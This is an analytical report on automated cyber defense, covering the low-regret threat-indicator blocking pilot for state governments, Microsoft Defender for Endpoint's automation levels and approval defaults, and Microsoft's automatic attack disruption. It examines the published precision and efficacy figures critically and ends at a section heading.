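| High benefit | Remove known malware, or lock an account after repeated failed logins. Vendors already automate these. | Deal with an essential website that attackers have compromised, or install a software patch. People oversee the response. |
| Low benefit | Block a suspect address that nobody in the organization has ever contacted. This is the best place to add automation. | Investigate further before acting. Automation is not advised. |

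Starting with low-benefit actions made sense because vendors had already automated most of the high-benefit, low-regret ones. Vendors can't easily automate the low-benefit ones, because whether anyone uses a particular address differs from one organization to the next. The laboratory also counts professional consequences as part of regret. It treats removing confirmed malware as low-regret partly because regulators, experts and peers accept the practice, so nobody is likely to be fired for it.

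In *Low-Regret Response Actions*, Watson and Hancock (2018) advised teams looking for more such actions to start with responses that existing policy already authorizes, then ask experienced analysts which decisions they consider routine and what they would have needed to know to call a harder case low-regret. This is a practical way to build a pre-approved action set, but the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study often gave wrong explanations for right decisions, so a team would do well to test the resulting rules against its logs.

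### How the software scores an indicator

The laboratory calls a block low-regret if it is "extremely unlikely to disrupt operations", whether or not the indicator is malicious. Charles Frick, who led the pilot, quoted a colleague's version in Route Fifty's *States testing automated, shared threat intelligence cut response time to minutes* (2020): "it's OK to be wrong as long as you're not sorry". Most scoring of threat information rates credibility instead. CISA's *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*, for example, rates whether information is confirmed, logical and consistent. This rating helps a recipient decide how far to trust an indicator, but it does not measure the disruption a wrongful block would cause.

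Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage*, describes the work of a sharing center such as MS-ISAC. Software first extracts suspicious indicators from incoming alerts and reports, using the context in which each arrived. It then sets aside anything on an allow list of resources that members depend on, such as search engines and popular domain name servers. The remaining indicators go through checks that depend on their type. The pilot's main checks were these:

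| Indicator | Condition for low regret | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Less than 30 days old | Few organizations can have come to depend on it |
| Internet address | On a block list and linked to at most two domains | Blocking it will not cut off many unrelated websites |
| File hash | The file has traits that malicious files share and legitimate files lack | Nobody needs the file |

For an address, an alert from a source that the analysts highly trusted could replace the last two checks. Frick's guide also counts any indicator as low-regret once trusted analysts are highly confident that it is malicious. These shortcuts, like the file check, depend on evidence about the threat, which the definition of low regret was supposed to make unnecessary. Even if an analyst is right that attackers have compromised a popular website, blocking it will stop people's work, unless someone has already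 put the site on the allow list.

In the laboratory's pilots, software could classify about a third of incoming threat information as low-regret within seconds. These indicators received a score of 2, which rose to 3 or 4 after analysts reviewed them. The center sent the indicators to members in a standard machine-readable format, with the reasons for the score. Everything else went to analysts.

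Each government then applied its own rules. IACD's *Shareable Automation and Orchestration Workflows* (2020) offers several versions of many workflows because organizations tolerate different risks. Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators*, recommends that the receiving software check whether existing tools already block the indicator and whether it is on a local allow list. The software then searches the organization's records and can block the indicator at once if no person or program there has ever used the address, website or file. In the laboratory's pilot work, up to 99% of the incoming indicators that were not false positives passed this last test.

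### One domain, step by step

Suppose employees at a city hall receive a phishing email with a link to a domain that imitates a benefits office. A network sensor raises an alert. The sharing center's software extracts the domain, finds that it isn't on any allow list, and looks up its registration date, which was six days ago. The center gives the domain a score of 2 and shares it with the other members.

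In another state, software receives the domain and finds that no existing tool blocks it and that it is not on the state's allow list. The logs show that no employee or program has ever contacted it. The software then blocks the domain through the web filter, though nobody has yet established who registered it or what its pages do. Many organizations remove such blocks after 7 to 30 days, so the center rescores or resends an indicator if it turns up again after a week.

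If the alert was a mistake and the domain belongs to a new florist, the state has blocked a website that none of its staff has ever visited. This is still false containment, but it does no damage unless someone at the state needs the site. Frick recommends building the workflow so that staff can easily undo a block if that happens.

The test works less well if the domain belongs to a vaccination booking service that a contractor set up last week and the state's clinics will start using on Monday. The checks cover only past activity, so a new domain that nobody has contacted passes both and is blocked. The clinics would be protected only if somebody had already added the service to the allow list, or if staff removed the block quickly on Monday morning.

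Cases like this should be rare, and that is the argument for approving the blocks in advance. Suppose a state automatically blocks 1,000 new domains and 300 of them turn out to be harmless. That is a precision of 70%, which would be alarming if the action were isolating laptops. But if only one harmless domain in 500 is ever needed while the block lasts, the expected number of disruptions is

300 × 1/500 = 0.6

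The state can tolerate a high rate of wrongful blocks because so few of them affect anyone. But the one-in-500 figure has to be accurate. The state can estimate it from its own logs by counting how often staff start using domains that passed the test, without needing any attacks or a shadow trial of the software's verdicts.

### The published results

| Process | Time from detecting an indicator to blocking it |
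|---|---|
| People do everything | About 3 days |
| Software does the work and a person approves | About 8 hours |
| Software acts without approval | About 3 minutes |

CISA gives three days as the average time for the manual process, while StateScoop says the process can often take that long. Either way, automating the work around the decision saved the most time, about 64 of the 72 hours, even though the software still waited for a person's approval. Dropping the approval saved most of the remaining eight hours, which matters only if attackers use the indicator during that time.

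Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that one state blocked 270,000 attacks on the day their source was first seen, and half a million over several days. StateScoop puts the same-day share at 56%. These numbers are less impressive than they look because the announcement does not define an attack. If each blocked connection counts as one, a single machine scanning a state's network could account for thousands. The figures also come from only one participant, and they do not show how many attempts would have succeeded or been stopped by the state's other defenses.

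The published results do not include a count of wrongful blocks. The laboratory and CISA both write of "near certainty" that a block will not disrupt operations, but this describes the method's goal. The 99% figure is the share of indicators that nobody had used before, and does not show what happened after the software blocked them. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that fewer than one block in 1,000 disrupts anyone's work would require 3,000 independent blocks without a disruption. It would be impossible to isolate servers that many times, but a busy feed could produce that many blocks fairly quickly. Frick's workflows already keep an audit record of blocks, so participants could have counted the ones they reversed and noted why.

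Frick reports that the organizations used analysts' time more efficiently by reviewing the automatic blocks afterwards than by reviewing each indicator first, but he gives no figures.

### Whether such safe blocks are worth making

A block may disturb nobody simply because nobody tries to reach the blocked domain. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three free lists of malicious domains with a week of lookups on a network serving hundreds of research and education institutions. Two of the lists had 55,451 domains in common, and users looked up only 27 of them, or about one in 2,000. This makes the laboratory's 99% believable, although a week is a much shorter history than the one its test examines. Nearly all of those blocks would have stopped no lookups that week. Software can make 2,000 blocks to get one that stops a lookup, which no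 analyst has time to do.

The more serious problem is that attackers can replace their indicators cheaply. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) explains this with the Pyramid of Pain, security researcher David Bianco's ranking of kinds of detection by how much trouble they cause an attacker. Recompiling a program to change its file hash takes less than an hour, and renting a server with a new address takes a day or two. Both cost almost nothing. Changing how an operation works can take months. The low-regret test makes the problem worse in one respect, because it favors blocking new domains that nobody depends on, which attackers can also abandon easily.

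Watson (2021), in *Deploying Indicators of Compromise (IOCs) for Network Defense*, argues that an indicator is most useful while attackers are reusing it against several organizations and security companies do not yet know about it. Once those companies mark it as malicious, their products block it for everyone, and the attacker often moves on. Watson therefore recommends acting fast on indicators from the early stages of an attack, such as phishing sites, and letting the blocks expire.

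The timing evidence mostly supports her. Phishing attacks typically end within a day of appearing on a blocklist, according to *INFERMAL* (2025), so a block will usually come too late if it takes three days instead of three minutes. Attackers do not always switch indicators, though. In the pilot, about 44% of the attacks that one state blocked came after the first day, from indicators the attackers could have replaced for almost nothing.

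But fast blocking can't make up for slow discovery. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) followed six critical software flaws and found that the first related indicators appeared between 2 and 30 days after the flaw became public. The 30-day limit on a domain's age may also exclude many real threats. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives a median detection time of 42.4 days for one major phishing blocklist, apparently counted from registration. If so, more than half of those domains would have been too old for the check when the blocklist detected them. The pilot's sensors may have caught domains sooner, but an attacker can avoid the check by letting a domain age for a month before using it.

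Low-regret blocking therefore looks worthwhile against attackers who use the same infrastructure on many victims, as is common in phishing, but it offers little protection against an intruder who sets up a new server for each target.

### What became of the pilot

After the pilot, the feed became available to MS-ISAC members across the country. MS-ISAC began redesigning its threat information service in late 2020, and subscribers to its new feeds grew from a few hundred to over 7,500, according to *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* by the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC. The nonprofit also removed stale sources in 2024, which it says greatly reduced false positives. It has charged for MS-ISAC membership since June 2025, after the federal government cut its funding.

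Automatic blocking of shared indicators is still in use in 2026. The Center for Internet Security's *Real-Time Indicator Feeds* lists it as one purpose of the current service, which draws on more than 200 sources. It is less clear whether the low-regret score is still used, because the center's *Standard Feed Formats* divides the feeds by source and by how widely members may share them, with no separate low-regret collection. The center also sends its indicators directly to a service that blocks malicious domains for members, according to its *A New Vision for Cyber Threat Intelligence at the MS-ISAC*. Small governments therefore don't have to build their own workflows, but they have less opportunity to check locally whether anyone uses a domain.

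CISA now labels its page on the pilot as archived content. IACD stopped holding its two-day community events because the laboratory believed the market had committed to automation and no longer needed them.

In later work, *From Indicators to Insight*, Frick (2026) describes a trial at a biotechnology campus that looked for combinations of attacker behavior, such as the steps involved in stealing genomic data. He reports no false positives in about 90 days but does not give the number of alerts, so readers can infer little about the error rate. The workflows reused the earlier approach of scoring and sharing in standard formats, but they only notified operators and did not block anything. Behavior is higher on the Pyramid of Pain than an address because it is harder for an attacker to change. It is also harder to block safely, since researchers on the campus copy large genomic files every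 day and a search of the logs could not show that nobody needs to copy them.

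## Microsoft Defender's move from waiting for approval to acting by default

Microsoft decided for many companies that its Defender for Endpoint software, which protects computers and servers, could remove malicious files without approval. It did this by changing a default setting, first for new customers in August 2020 and then for some existing ones in February 2021. In the low-regret pilot, each government had decided for itself which blocks its software could make alone.

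The setting governed automated investigation and response (AIR), which Microsoft modeled on the steps a human analyst takes. AIR mostly removed or stopped things on a single machine, while a separate Defender feature, attack disruption, cuts machines off and disables accounts during an attack. Still, wrongly removing a file can do more harm than wrongly blocking a website that nobody visits, because someone using the computer may need the file.

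### From an alert to a proposed action

Suppose Defender raises an alert about a program that the accountant has just downloaded. According to *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, by a Microsoft employee who posts as israelcohen (2021), an investigation begins on the laptop immediately. It starts with the program and moves on to related files, processes, services and registry keys, which are Windows settings that can, for example, make a program start whenever the computer does.

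AIR then gave each piece of evidence a verdict of malicious, suspicious or no threats found. A malicious verdict produced a remediation action. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* lists six of these: quarantine a file, kill a process, stop a service, disable a driver, remove a registry key and remove a scheduled task. The accountant's download might need three of them, to kill the running program, quarantine its file and remove a scheduled task that would restart it.

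An investigation could also spread to other devices. If the same file turned up on a colleague's laptop, AIR began examining that laptop too. According to Microsoft, the expansion needed a person's approval once it reached 10 or more devices. This limit could delay the response to a threat on many machines, which is the kind a team most wants to deal with quickly. But if Defender misjudged a legitimate program that the whole company used, the investigation would pause for approval before it reached most of the hundreds of machines with that program.

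### One infected file at five levels

The automation level determined what happened after a malicious verdict. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes five levels. The table shows what would happen to the accountant's malicious file at each level, depending on its folder.

| Automation level | File in Downloads | File in Documents | File in the Windows folder |
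|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Quarantines it | Quarantines it | Quarantines it |
| Semi, approval for core folders | Quarantines it | Quarantines it | Asks first |
| Semi, approval for non-temporary folders | Quarantines it | Asks first | Asks first |
| Semi, approval for all folders | Asks first | Asks first | Asks first |
| No automated response | Does not investigate | Does not investigate | Does not investigate |

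All three semi-automatic levels required approval before acting on items judged only "suspicious", whatever folder they were in. In its descriptions of full automation, Microsoft promises automatic removal only for items judged malicious, so even the highest level did not cover everything Defender flagged.

The two middle levels used a file's location as a rough guide to how much harm quarantining it by mistake could do. A Downloads folder rarely holds anything a business depends on, whereas quarantining a genuine Windows file can stop a computer from working. However, an attacker with administrator rights could put malware in the Windows folder, where it would have received the same delay as a real system file.

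Customers could set a different level for each group of devices. Microsoft's *Create and manage device groups* explains that a company defines groups by device name, domain, tag or operating system. A company could, for example, let Defender remove files from staff laptops without asking but require approval on servers. Together with the folder rules, this came close to delegating authority by action class. However, a device that matched several groups joined only the highest-ranked one. If a company ranked its "finance" group above its "servers" group, a payroll server that matched both would get the level meant for the accountants' laptops.

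### Seven days without an answer

When Defender needed approval, it listed the action on the "Pending" tab of the Action Center, the page for remediation actions. Someone on the security team then had to open the page, read the evidence and select "Approve" or "Reject". Microsoft states in its description of the all-folders level that pending actions time out after seven days and that a timeout has the same effect as a rejection, so Defender did not carry out the action unless someone approved it.

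If Defender proposed quarantining the accountant's file at 02:11 on a Saturday, the request would lapse at 02:11 the following Saturday, and AIR would leave the file alone. Seven days is about 350 times the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports. The timeout therefore only determined how long an old request stayed on the list, and did nothing to speed up a decision during an attack.

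A team that opened the Action Center every Monday would see each request before it expired, although some would be nearly a week old. A small company whose only IT manager took a two-week holiday would lose every request from the first week. The accountant's laptop would still have some protection, because Defender's antivirus program can block malware independently of AIR. But any malware that AIR had found and the antivirus program had missed would stay on the laptop.

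Treating silence as rejection also makes the approval record misleading. A company might reasonably check how often its analysts approved Defender's proposals before deciding whether to give it more authority. If they approved 60 of 100 proposals, rejected 2 and never opened the other 38, they agreed with Defender on 60 of the 62 they reviewed, or about 97%. Counting the lapsed requests as rejections would lower that rate to 60%, and the company would mistake its analysts' failure to review requests for unreliability in Defender.

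Customers could be in this position without having chosen it, because the all-folders level was the original default for any tenant (an organization's account with Microsoft) that was created before 16 August 2020 and had no device groups. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells managed detection and response, says such a customer may have spent years with Defender detecting threats, proposing remediation and "waiting for a click nobody gives". Everywan says this is its own inference from the documentation, and it does not count the customers affected. According to israelcohen, however, Microsoft had seen thousands of cases in which fully automated customers contained threats while others on the old default remained at high risk because approvals took so long.

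### Two changes of default

Microsoft first made full automation the default for new tenants created on or after 16 August 2020 that had no device groups. In January 2021 it announced that it would also switch existing customers to full automation if they had opted into public previews, its early-access program. It gave them 30 days' notice before the change on 16 February.

| Customer | Default level |
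|---|---|
| Tenant from before 16 August 2020, not on public previews | Approval for all folders |
| Tenant from before 16 August 2020, on public previews | Approval for all folders until 16 February 2021, then full |
| Tenant from 16 August 2020 or later | Full |
| Defender for Business, the version for smaller companies | Full, and the customer cannot change it |

The first three rows apply to tenants without device groups. Microsoft did not change levels that customers had already set for device groups, and customers could reverse the new default. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Enables Automatic Remediation in Defender for Endpoint* reported that customers could reverse it, but also said remediation would now apply to all identified threats. This slightly overstates the change, because suspicious files were not included.

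Microsoft had treated a customer's silence about a request to remove one file as a refusal, but it treated silence about the announcement from customers on public previews as permission to remove every malicious file from then on. Silence about the announcement is weaker evidence of consent, since a customer who never opened the Action Center had probably not read the blog post announcing the change either. Still, these customers had not chosen the old default, and the new one at least did not depend on their attention.

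israelcohen gives several reasons for the change. Microsoft had improved its malware detection and its investigation infrastructure, and it had added a way to undo remediation. It also had data on how much malware customers removed at different levels.

The claim about detection is plausible, but the post gives no error rate from before or after the improvement. Microsoft was unusually well placed to publish one, because a vendor with customers around the world could count 300 quarantined files very quickly, while the hypothetical company in the earlier example needed 15 months to collect 300 isolations. Microsoft could have reported how often customers restored a file after an automatic removal, with separate figures for Windows folders and servers.

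The undo option is a stronger argument for full automation. From the Action Center, a team could restore a quarantined file on one device or on every device where Defender had removed it. This could not recover lost work time, but it limited the damage from mistakes that someone noticed. People also tend to complain when a file is wrongly removed or a device is wrongly isolated, while a pending action goes unnoticed if nobody opens the queue. With full automation, a company with few security staff mostly needed someone to respond to complaints instead of someone to check the queue.

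### Testing the 40% figure

Microsoft's only published number comes from israelcohen, who reports that, over the previous year, Defender removed 40% more "high-confidence malware samples" for fully automated organizations than for those that had chosen or kept a lower automation level.

Microsoft did not assign customers to levels at random. For most of that year full automation was not the default, so many of the customers using it had turned it on themselves. They may have had more active security teams, which would probably have removed more malware at any level. They may also have had more computers, or employees who downloaded more malware. The post does not say whether Microsoft adjusted for any of this, or whether the 40% is per customer or per device. It also does not say whether "lower levels" includes "No automated response", where AIR removed nothing.

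Full automation was also almost certain to remove more malicious files than semi-automation. Suppose two identical groups of customers each have 1,000 malicious files, and Defender finds all of them. Full automation removes all 1,000, while semi-automation removes only those that someone approves, which is at most 1,000. The comparison could therefore only show how many fewer files semi-automation removed.

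The size is informative, if one is willing to assume that the groups really were alike. If full automation removed 1,000 files and this was 40% more than the other group managed, the other group removed

1,000 / 1.4 ≈ 714

and left 286 in place. That would mean that customers on lower levels failed to remove about 29% of the malware Defender had found. Some of those files may have been deliberate rejections, but there is little reason to reject many samples that are high-confidence malware. Most of the shortfall would then come from requests that nobody answered and from customers who had turned investigations off. The real share could be quite different, since the groups were probably not alike.

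The figure may even understate the harm from waiting. A file that an analyst approves for removal on the sixth day counts the same as one that Defender removes within seconds, although the first file has had six days to do damage.

The figure doesn't measure how many legitimate files Defender removes by mistake. Suppose Defender wrongly flags 20 legitimate files in each group. Full automation removes all 20, while careful analysts might have kept 15 of them. A count of malware samples would leave out these mistakes, or might even include some as successes if Microsoft used Defender's own verdicts to decide which samples were "high-confidence". A customer deciding whether to accept full automation needs to know how much malware and how many legitimate files it removes, but Microsoft's documentation gives only the malware figure before calling full automation "reliable, efficient, and safe".

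The change of default gave Microsoft a chance to measure the effect better, because it moved one set of existing customers on 16 February 2021 and left another set where it was. Comparing both sets before and after that date would have removed much of the self-selection problem, although customers who join preview programs are not typical. Microsoft's documentation kept using the old number instead. In 2024 it described the 40% as a finding from "the past year", and Everywan found the same wording at the end of August 2026, more than five years after the original announcement.

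So the 40% supports the claim that requiring approval left a good deal of known malware in place because many customers did not answer. It does not show that Defender's verdicts were accurate enough to act on without review. The unanswered requests are a serious argument against the old default for a company with nobody watching the queue, but a much weaker one for a company whose analysts answer within minutes.

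Analysts at a company of the second kind may instead complain that Defender closes incidents before they have reviewed them. Aar123 (2026), in *Observed Automation Discrepancies*, describes this happening to incidents with high-severity alerts, including a phishing case in which Defender had only partly remediated the sole alert. Aar123, whose forum profile has a Microsoft label, also found these closures harder to trace than those made by a customer's own rules. Someone replied that partial remediation can occur when some actions are complete and others still await approval. This is one forum thread about the wider Defender suite, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It does suggest that permission to remove a threat can come with permission to close the case, which was the more dangerous of the two in Canale's simulation.

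### The retirement of the separate investigation

In 2026 Microsoft removed AIR as a distinct feature of Defender for Endpoint. Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026) announced this on 1 July and gave customers until 1 September to act. An update on 28 August dropped that deadline from the opening statement and kept "early September" for the rollout. It still warned that scripts used to start investigations would stop working after 1 September.

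Until then, an analyst could select a device that looked risky and start an investigation by hand or with a script. Microsoft now tells customers to run a full antivirus scan instead. It says AIR's protective functions are already part of Defender's antivirus program, which detects and responds automatically, and that the change will "lift the onus of protection from customers".

A scan is a poor substitute for some uses of the old button. Everywan notes that a scan looks for bad files on one machine, while an investigation followed a threat to other machines and gave a verdict on each piece of evidence. Analysts now need another way to find out how far an intruder has got. Microsoft also acknowledges that AIR will no longer appear as its own type of investigation, which may affect monitoring and compliance reports.

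The retirement notice does not mention the five automation levels, the seven-day timeout or the Action Center. Microsoft's other pages show that the levels survived at least until the eve of the change:

- In March 2026, Microsoft's setup instructions still told customers to choose a level for each device group. They also noted that Microsoft had removed the separate switch for automated investigation, which was now on by default.
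- In June 2026, Microsoft's page on device groups still offered all five levels, under slightly different names. "Core folders" had become "system folders", for example.
- On 31 August 2026, the day before the deadline, Everywan read Microsoft's page on the levels and found all five, along with the seven-day timeout, below a box announcing the retirement.

These pages show that the settings remained, but not what they still control. Microsoft defined the levels as rules for actions that follow an AIR investigation. If AIR no longer runs separately and the antivirus program responds automatically, a file on a "Semi" device probably no longer waits for approval. But the antivirus program may check the level before it acts, or some pending actions may now come from other parts of Defender. A company that relies on approval for its servers can't settle this from the settings page, but it can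 check whether new requests have appeared on the "Pending" tab since early September and whether the "History" tab lists files that Defender removed from those servers without approval.

According to the notice, the version of AIR in Defender for Office 365, which protects email, remains unchanged. That version has also been moving toward acting without approval, but later. In 2024, Microsoft's documentation stated that it took no remediation action without approval. During 2025, Microsoft introduced automatic remediation for groups of messages that contain a malicious link or file, and in September it announced an extension to malicious messages that resemble one another. With this extension, according to Microsoft, AIR can "automatically approve all pending remediation actions it generates". No person approves these actions individually, and the customer now decides whether to leave the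 automatic setting on.

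## Microsoft's attack disruption, tested silently before it acts

In November 2022, Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption in Defender. The feature is on by default and cuts off machines and accounts during an attack without asking the customer for approval. Microsoft decides when a detector (a rule or model that recognizes one pattern of attack) is accurate enough to act, whereas Defender's approval levels let each company decide when removing a file needed a person's consent.

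### From scattered alerts to containment

Microsoft describes attack disruption in three stages. Defender first combines alerts from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into a single incident. It then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls and is using to spread, and finally it contains them. The first stage matters because a single alert rarely justifies cutting anyone off. An administrator working to a deadline may reset a password at four in the morning. The reset is more suspicious if the same account then scans the network and runs a tool for stealing passwords.

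Microsoft gives this account of an attack on a medical research lab in August 2023. At about 4 a.m. on a Friday, intruders on a machine without Defender reset the password of the lab's default domain administrator account, which controls the whole Windows network. Within minutes they were scanning for shared folders. They then opened a remote session on a database server that did run Defender, tried to tamper with its security software and ran credential-stealing tools. The account's activity was unusual because it had not appeared on any protected machine in months. Defender combined this with the server's alerts and classified the account as compromised. Protected machines across the lab then began blocking the account's access to files, which stopped the scan.

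That did not remove the intruders. The lab's analysts still had to end sessions on two servers and disable the administrator account themselves.

### Four containment actions

| Action | Effect | Enforced by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Protected machines refuse traffic to and from the suspect machine | The other machines running Defender | Does little where no such machines are nearby |
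| Contain user | Protected machines refuse some or all of the account's sign-ins, file access and remote commands, and can end its open sessions | Every machine running Defender | The account still works elsewhere |
| Disable user | The account stops working | The company's account directory | An attacker who controls the directory can reverse it |
| Isolate device | The suspect machine drops nearly all of its own network traffic | Defender on the suspect machine | Requires Defender on that machine |

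Suppose an intruder has stolen an accountant's password. If Defender contains her account, neither she nor the intruder can reach files on protected servers, but she can probably still read email on her phone. If Defender disables the account, she loses access to email too.

Isolation is the newest of the four and went into preview in May 2026. Microsoft added it because more attackers were establishing themselves on the first machine they reached, where malicious code keeps running even if Defender contains the user. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a practitioner's analysis, explains how isolating a device differs from containing it. A contained laptop in a coffee shop can still communicate with the attacker because no protected machine is there to block its traffic. Isolation makes the laptop cut its own connection. If the laptop is offline when Defender tries to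 isolate it, Defender retries for up to three days.

Automatic isolation applies only to workstations running Defender. It ends after a set period, as iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports, so a mistaken isolation ends even if nobody notices it. The same limit would also release a compromised machine that nobody has cleaned.

### A shadow trial run by the vendor

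Microsoft runs each new detector in audit mode before letting it contain anything, then releases it gradually if it meets quality requirements. Microsoft's experts keep reviewing what the detectors do after release, and staff are on call around the clock for anomalies.

As with quarantined files, Microsoft can collect cases far faster than any one customer. It reported disabling or containing 120,000 accounts in six months, or about 660 a day. Any single detector accounts for only part of that total, and many of the accounts come from the same attacks, so they are not independent cases. Even so, a few weeks of audit mode could expose a bad detector that no single customer would have caught.

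Customers bear the risk but do not see the trial, and Microsoft's description does not give the length of the audit period, the number of cases a detector needs, or results for particular kinds of company. Customers also have trouble running their own trials. mtcsb (2024), in *Disable Defender for Identity Automation*, wanted to start with detection only but found no setting for it, just a list for excluding users one by one. In another forum thread, *Automated Attack Disruption Testing*, danny_grasso (2025) asked about simulations for testing the feature. The head of Microsoft's attack disruption team replied in April 2026 that a way for customers to test it themselves was still in development.

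A company could test attack disruption in a roundabout way by opting out of it for a few months and comparing the alerts with its analysts' decisions before opting back in. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, a company can opt out entirely by opening a support case. It still receives the related alerts, but Defender takes no automatic action. The company would lose the protection in the meantime, though, and one with two serious intrusions a year would learn almost nothing about the error rate.

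A local test may also go out of date quickly. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) repeatedly attacked an eight-machine lab with an automated tool sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. Defender logged 111 blocks by user containment on 18 May and 991 on 20 May, with the same configuration. They conclude that Defender's autonomous behavior had changed.

That may be right, but there are other explanations. Microsoft says these log entries record attempts blocked because a user is already contained, so one containment decision can produce hundreds of them. Alerts left over from earlier tests had also raised the machines' risk scores and made Defender more aggressive, and Prinos and Brush only later began fully clearing them between runs. If those alerts were the cause, Defender's response to an attack depends partly on recent activity on the network, which a customer would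 also want to know before relying on one test.

### What the 99% standard measures

For containment actions, Microsoft says it maintains a confidence level of at least 99% on production data, and it defines confidence as the precision of its detectors. At exactly 99%, one containment in every hundred would be wrong. Applied to the 120,000 accounts, this gives

120,000 × 0.01 = 1,200

wrongly contained accounts in six months, or about 200 a month across all customers. This is the reader's arithmetic from two published numbers. Microsoft has not reported 1,200 errors, and describes all 120,000 accounts as compromised.

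The real number of errors could be much lower. The Microsoft post that gives the count also says attack disruption acts only above 99.99% confidence, which would mean about 12 errors instead of 1,200. But the two percentages may measure different things. The 99.99% refers to confidence that an attack is taking place, and Defender could be right about that but still contain the wrong account. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Defender was disrupting about 68,000 attacks a month with "over 99% confidence". If that standard applied to whole attacks, up to 680 disruptions a month could be mistaken.

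It is unclear how Microsoft counts a mistake that affects several accounts. It assesses each "detector hit", so one false hit that locked out ten people might count as one error. Microsoft sorts hits into true and false by combining machine learning outputs, correlation across its products and expert classification. The first two resemble the evidence Defender acted on, so if Defender misclassified an unusual but legitimate administrative job as an attack, the grading could repeat the error unless an expert looked at it or the customer complained. Microsoft does not say whether it counts the containments that customers reverse.

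The figure is also an average over customers. Suppose Defender makes 1,000 containments, 950 of them at ordinary companies and 50 at companies whose administrators use the same remote tools as attackers:

| Customers | Containments | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary companies | 950 | 3 | 99.7% |
| Companies with unusual administration | 50 | 7 | 86% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

Microsoft would meet its standard, and a company in the second group could not tell that the 99% did not apply to it.

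Precision also gives every mistake the same weight, whether Defender locks out an intern or the only administrator on duty. Even a correct containment, which would count as a success in the precision figure, can be disruptive. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a SANS Institute student paper (Enriquez, 2026), discusses an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), the analysts did not realize that Defender was responsible, so they mistook the growing restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

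Missed attacks do not affect precision. In the tests by Prinos and Brush, whenever containment fired after the agents had changed Defender's policies, it contained essentially only the account through which the attacker had entered. Defender contained none of the administrator accounts or the several other ordinary accounts that the attacker used. Its precision would still have been perfect, though the tests covered only one lab and one automated attacker.

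Microsoft developed a separate set of detectors for critical servers. In *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, DorFenigshtein (2025) reports that Defender would previously have missed about 40% of the incidents that triggered them. DorFenigshtein does not estimate how many incidents Defender still misses.

Microsoft has published better evidence about an agent with much less power. Its Dynamic Threat Detection Agent looks through incidents for malicious activity that existing alerts have missed and writes new alerts, but it contains nothing. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) evaluates it with customers' feedback and expert labels. Security Point Break (2026) gives the results by stage of attack:

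| Stage of attack | Correct alerts | False alerts | Organizations | Precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 86 | 32 | 71 | 72.9% (64.1–80.2%) |
| Execution | 159 | 38 | 78 | 80.7% (74.6–85.7%) |
| After compromise | 626 | 147 | 150 | 81.0% (78.1–83.6%) |

A precision of 81% is tolerable for alerts because an analyst reads them before anyone loses access, though it would be far too low for containment. But the table shows how many cases each percentage is based on and that the agent does worse on the first stage of an attack. A similar table for attack disruption, with a row for each action and kind of machine, would be far more useful to a customer than the 99% figure.

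### How the authority grew

| Date | Addition |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Attack disruption introduced. Early actions were containing a device and disabling a user. |
| October 2023 | Contain user, in preview |
| April 2025 | Partial containment of critical servers, and blocking of addresses that belong to machines Defender does not manage |
| November 2025 | Predictive shielding, which blocks an attacker's likely next steps, and extension to outside services |
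| May 2026 | Isolate device, in preview and for workstations only |
| November 2026 | Vulnerability shielding, in preview, which temporarily protects software that lacks a patch |

D365 Hub's *Automatic disruption of ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*, a copy of an early Microsoft post, argues that analysts have less than 20 minutes to respond once an attacker starts deploying ransomware. Microsoft therefore began with disruptive actions and relied on a high standard of evidence for them, unlike the low-regret pilot, which began with harmless actions.

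Microsoft instead narrowed the action it takes on critical servers. Domain controllers check who may sign in to a Windows network, and cutting one off completely could stop everyone from working. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) describes a measure that blocks only the network functions the attacker is using and leaves the essential ones running.

Microsoft also acts on weaker signals there, even though a mistake on those machines would do the most harm. DorFenigshtein explains that critical servers have little routine activity, so an alert on one is more likely to be real. Suppose a detector fires on 10 attacks and 90 harmless jobs among workstations, for a precision of 10%. On domain controllers, the same detector might fire on 10 attacks and one harmless job, for a precision of 91%. That would still fall short of 99%, so the detector would need supporting evidence before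 it could act.

Predictive shielding is harder to judge by precision. Microsoft describes it as blocking specific tactics during an attack just before the attacker tries them. If the block works, nobody can observe whether the attacker would have tried the tactic, so a reviewer can confirm that the attack was real but not that the prediction was right. SC Media's *Microsoft boosts security with AI, automation* (2025) reports that Microsoft extended attack disruption to other companies' services at the same time. The preview now covers Okta, which manages sign-ins, and Amazon's cloud.

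With vulnerability shielding, the authority to act depends on whether an attack is under way. Before an attack, an agent proposes a temporary restriction on a vulnerable machine, simulates its effect against 90 days of the company's past activity, and waits for approval. During an attack, Defender applies such restrictions on its own. Microsoft says it uses "the same confidence and technology" as in the rest of attack disruption. The simulation is similar to the log search in the low-regret pilot, and neither can detect a connection that someone will need for the first time in the future.

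### Exclusions and undo
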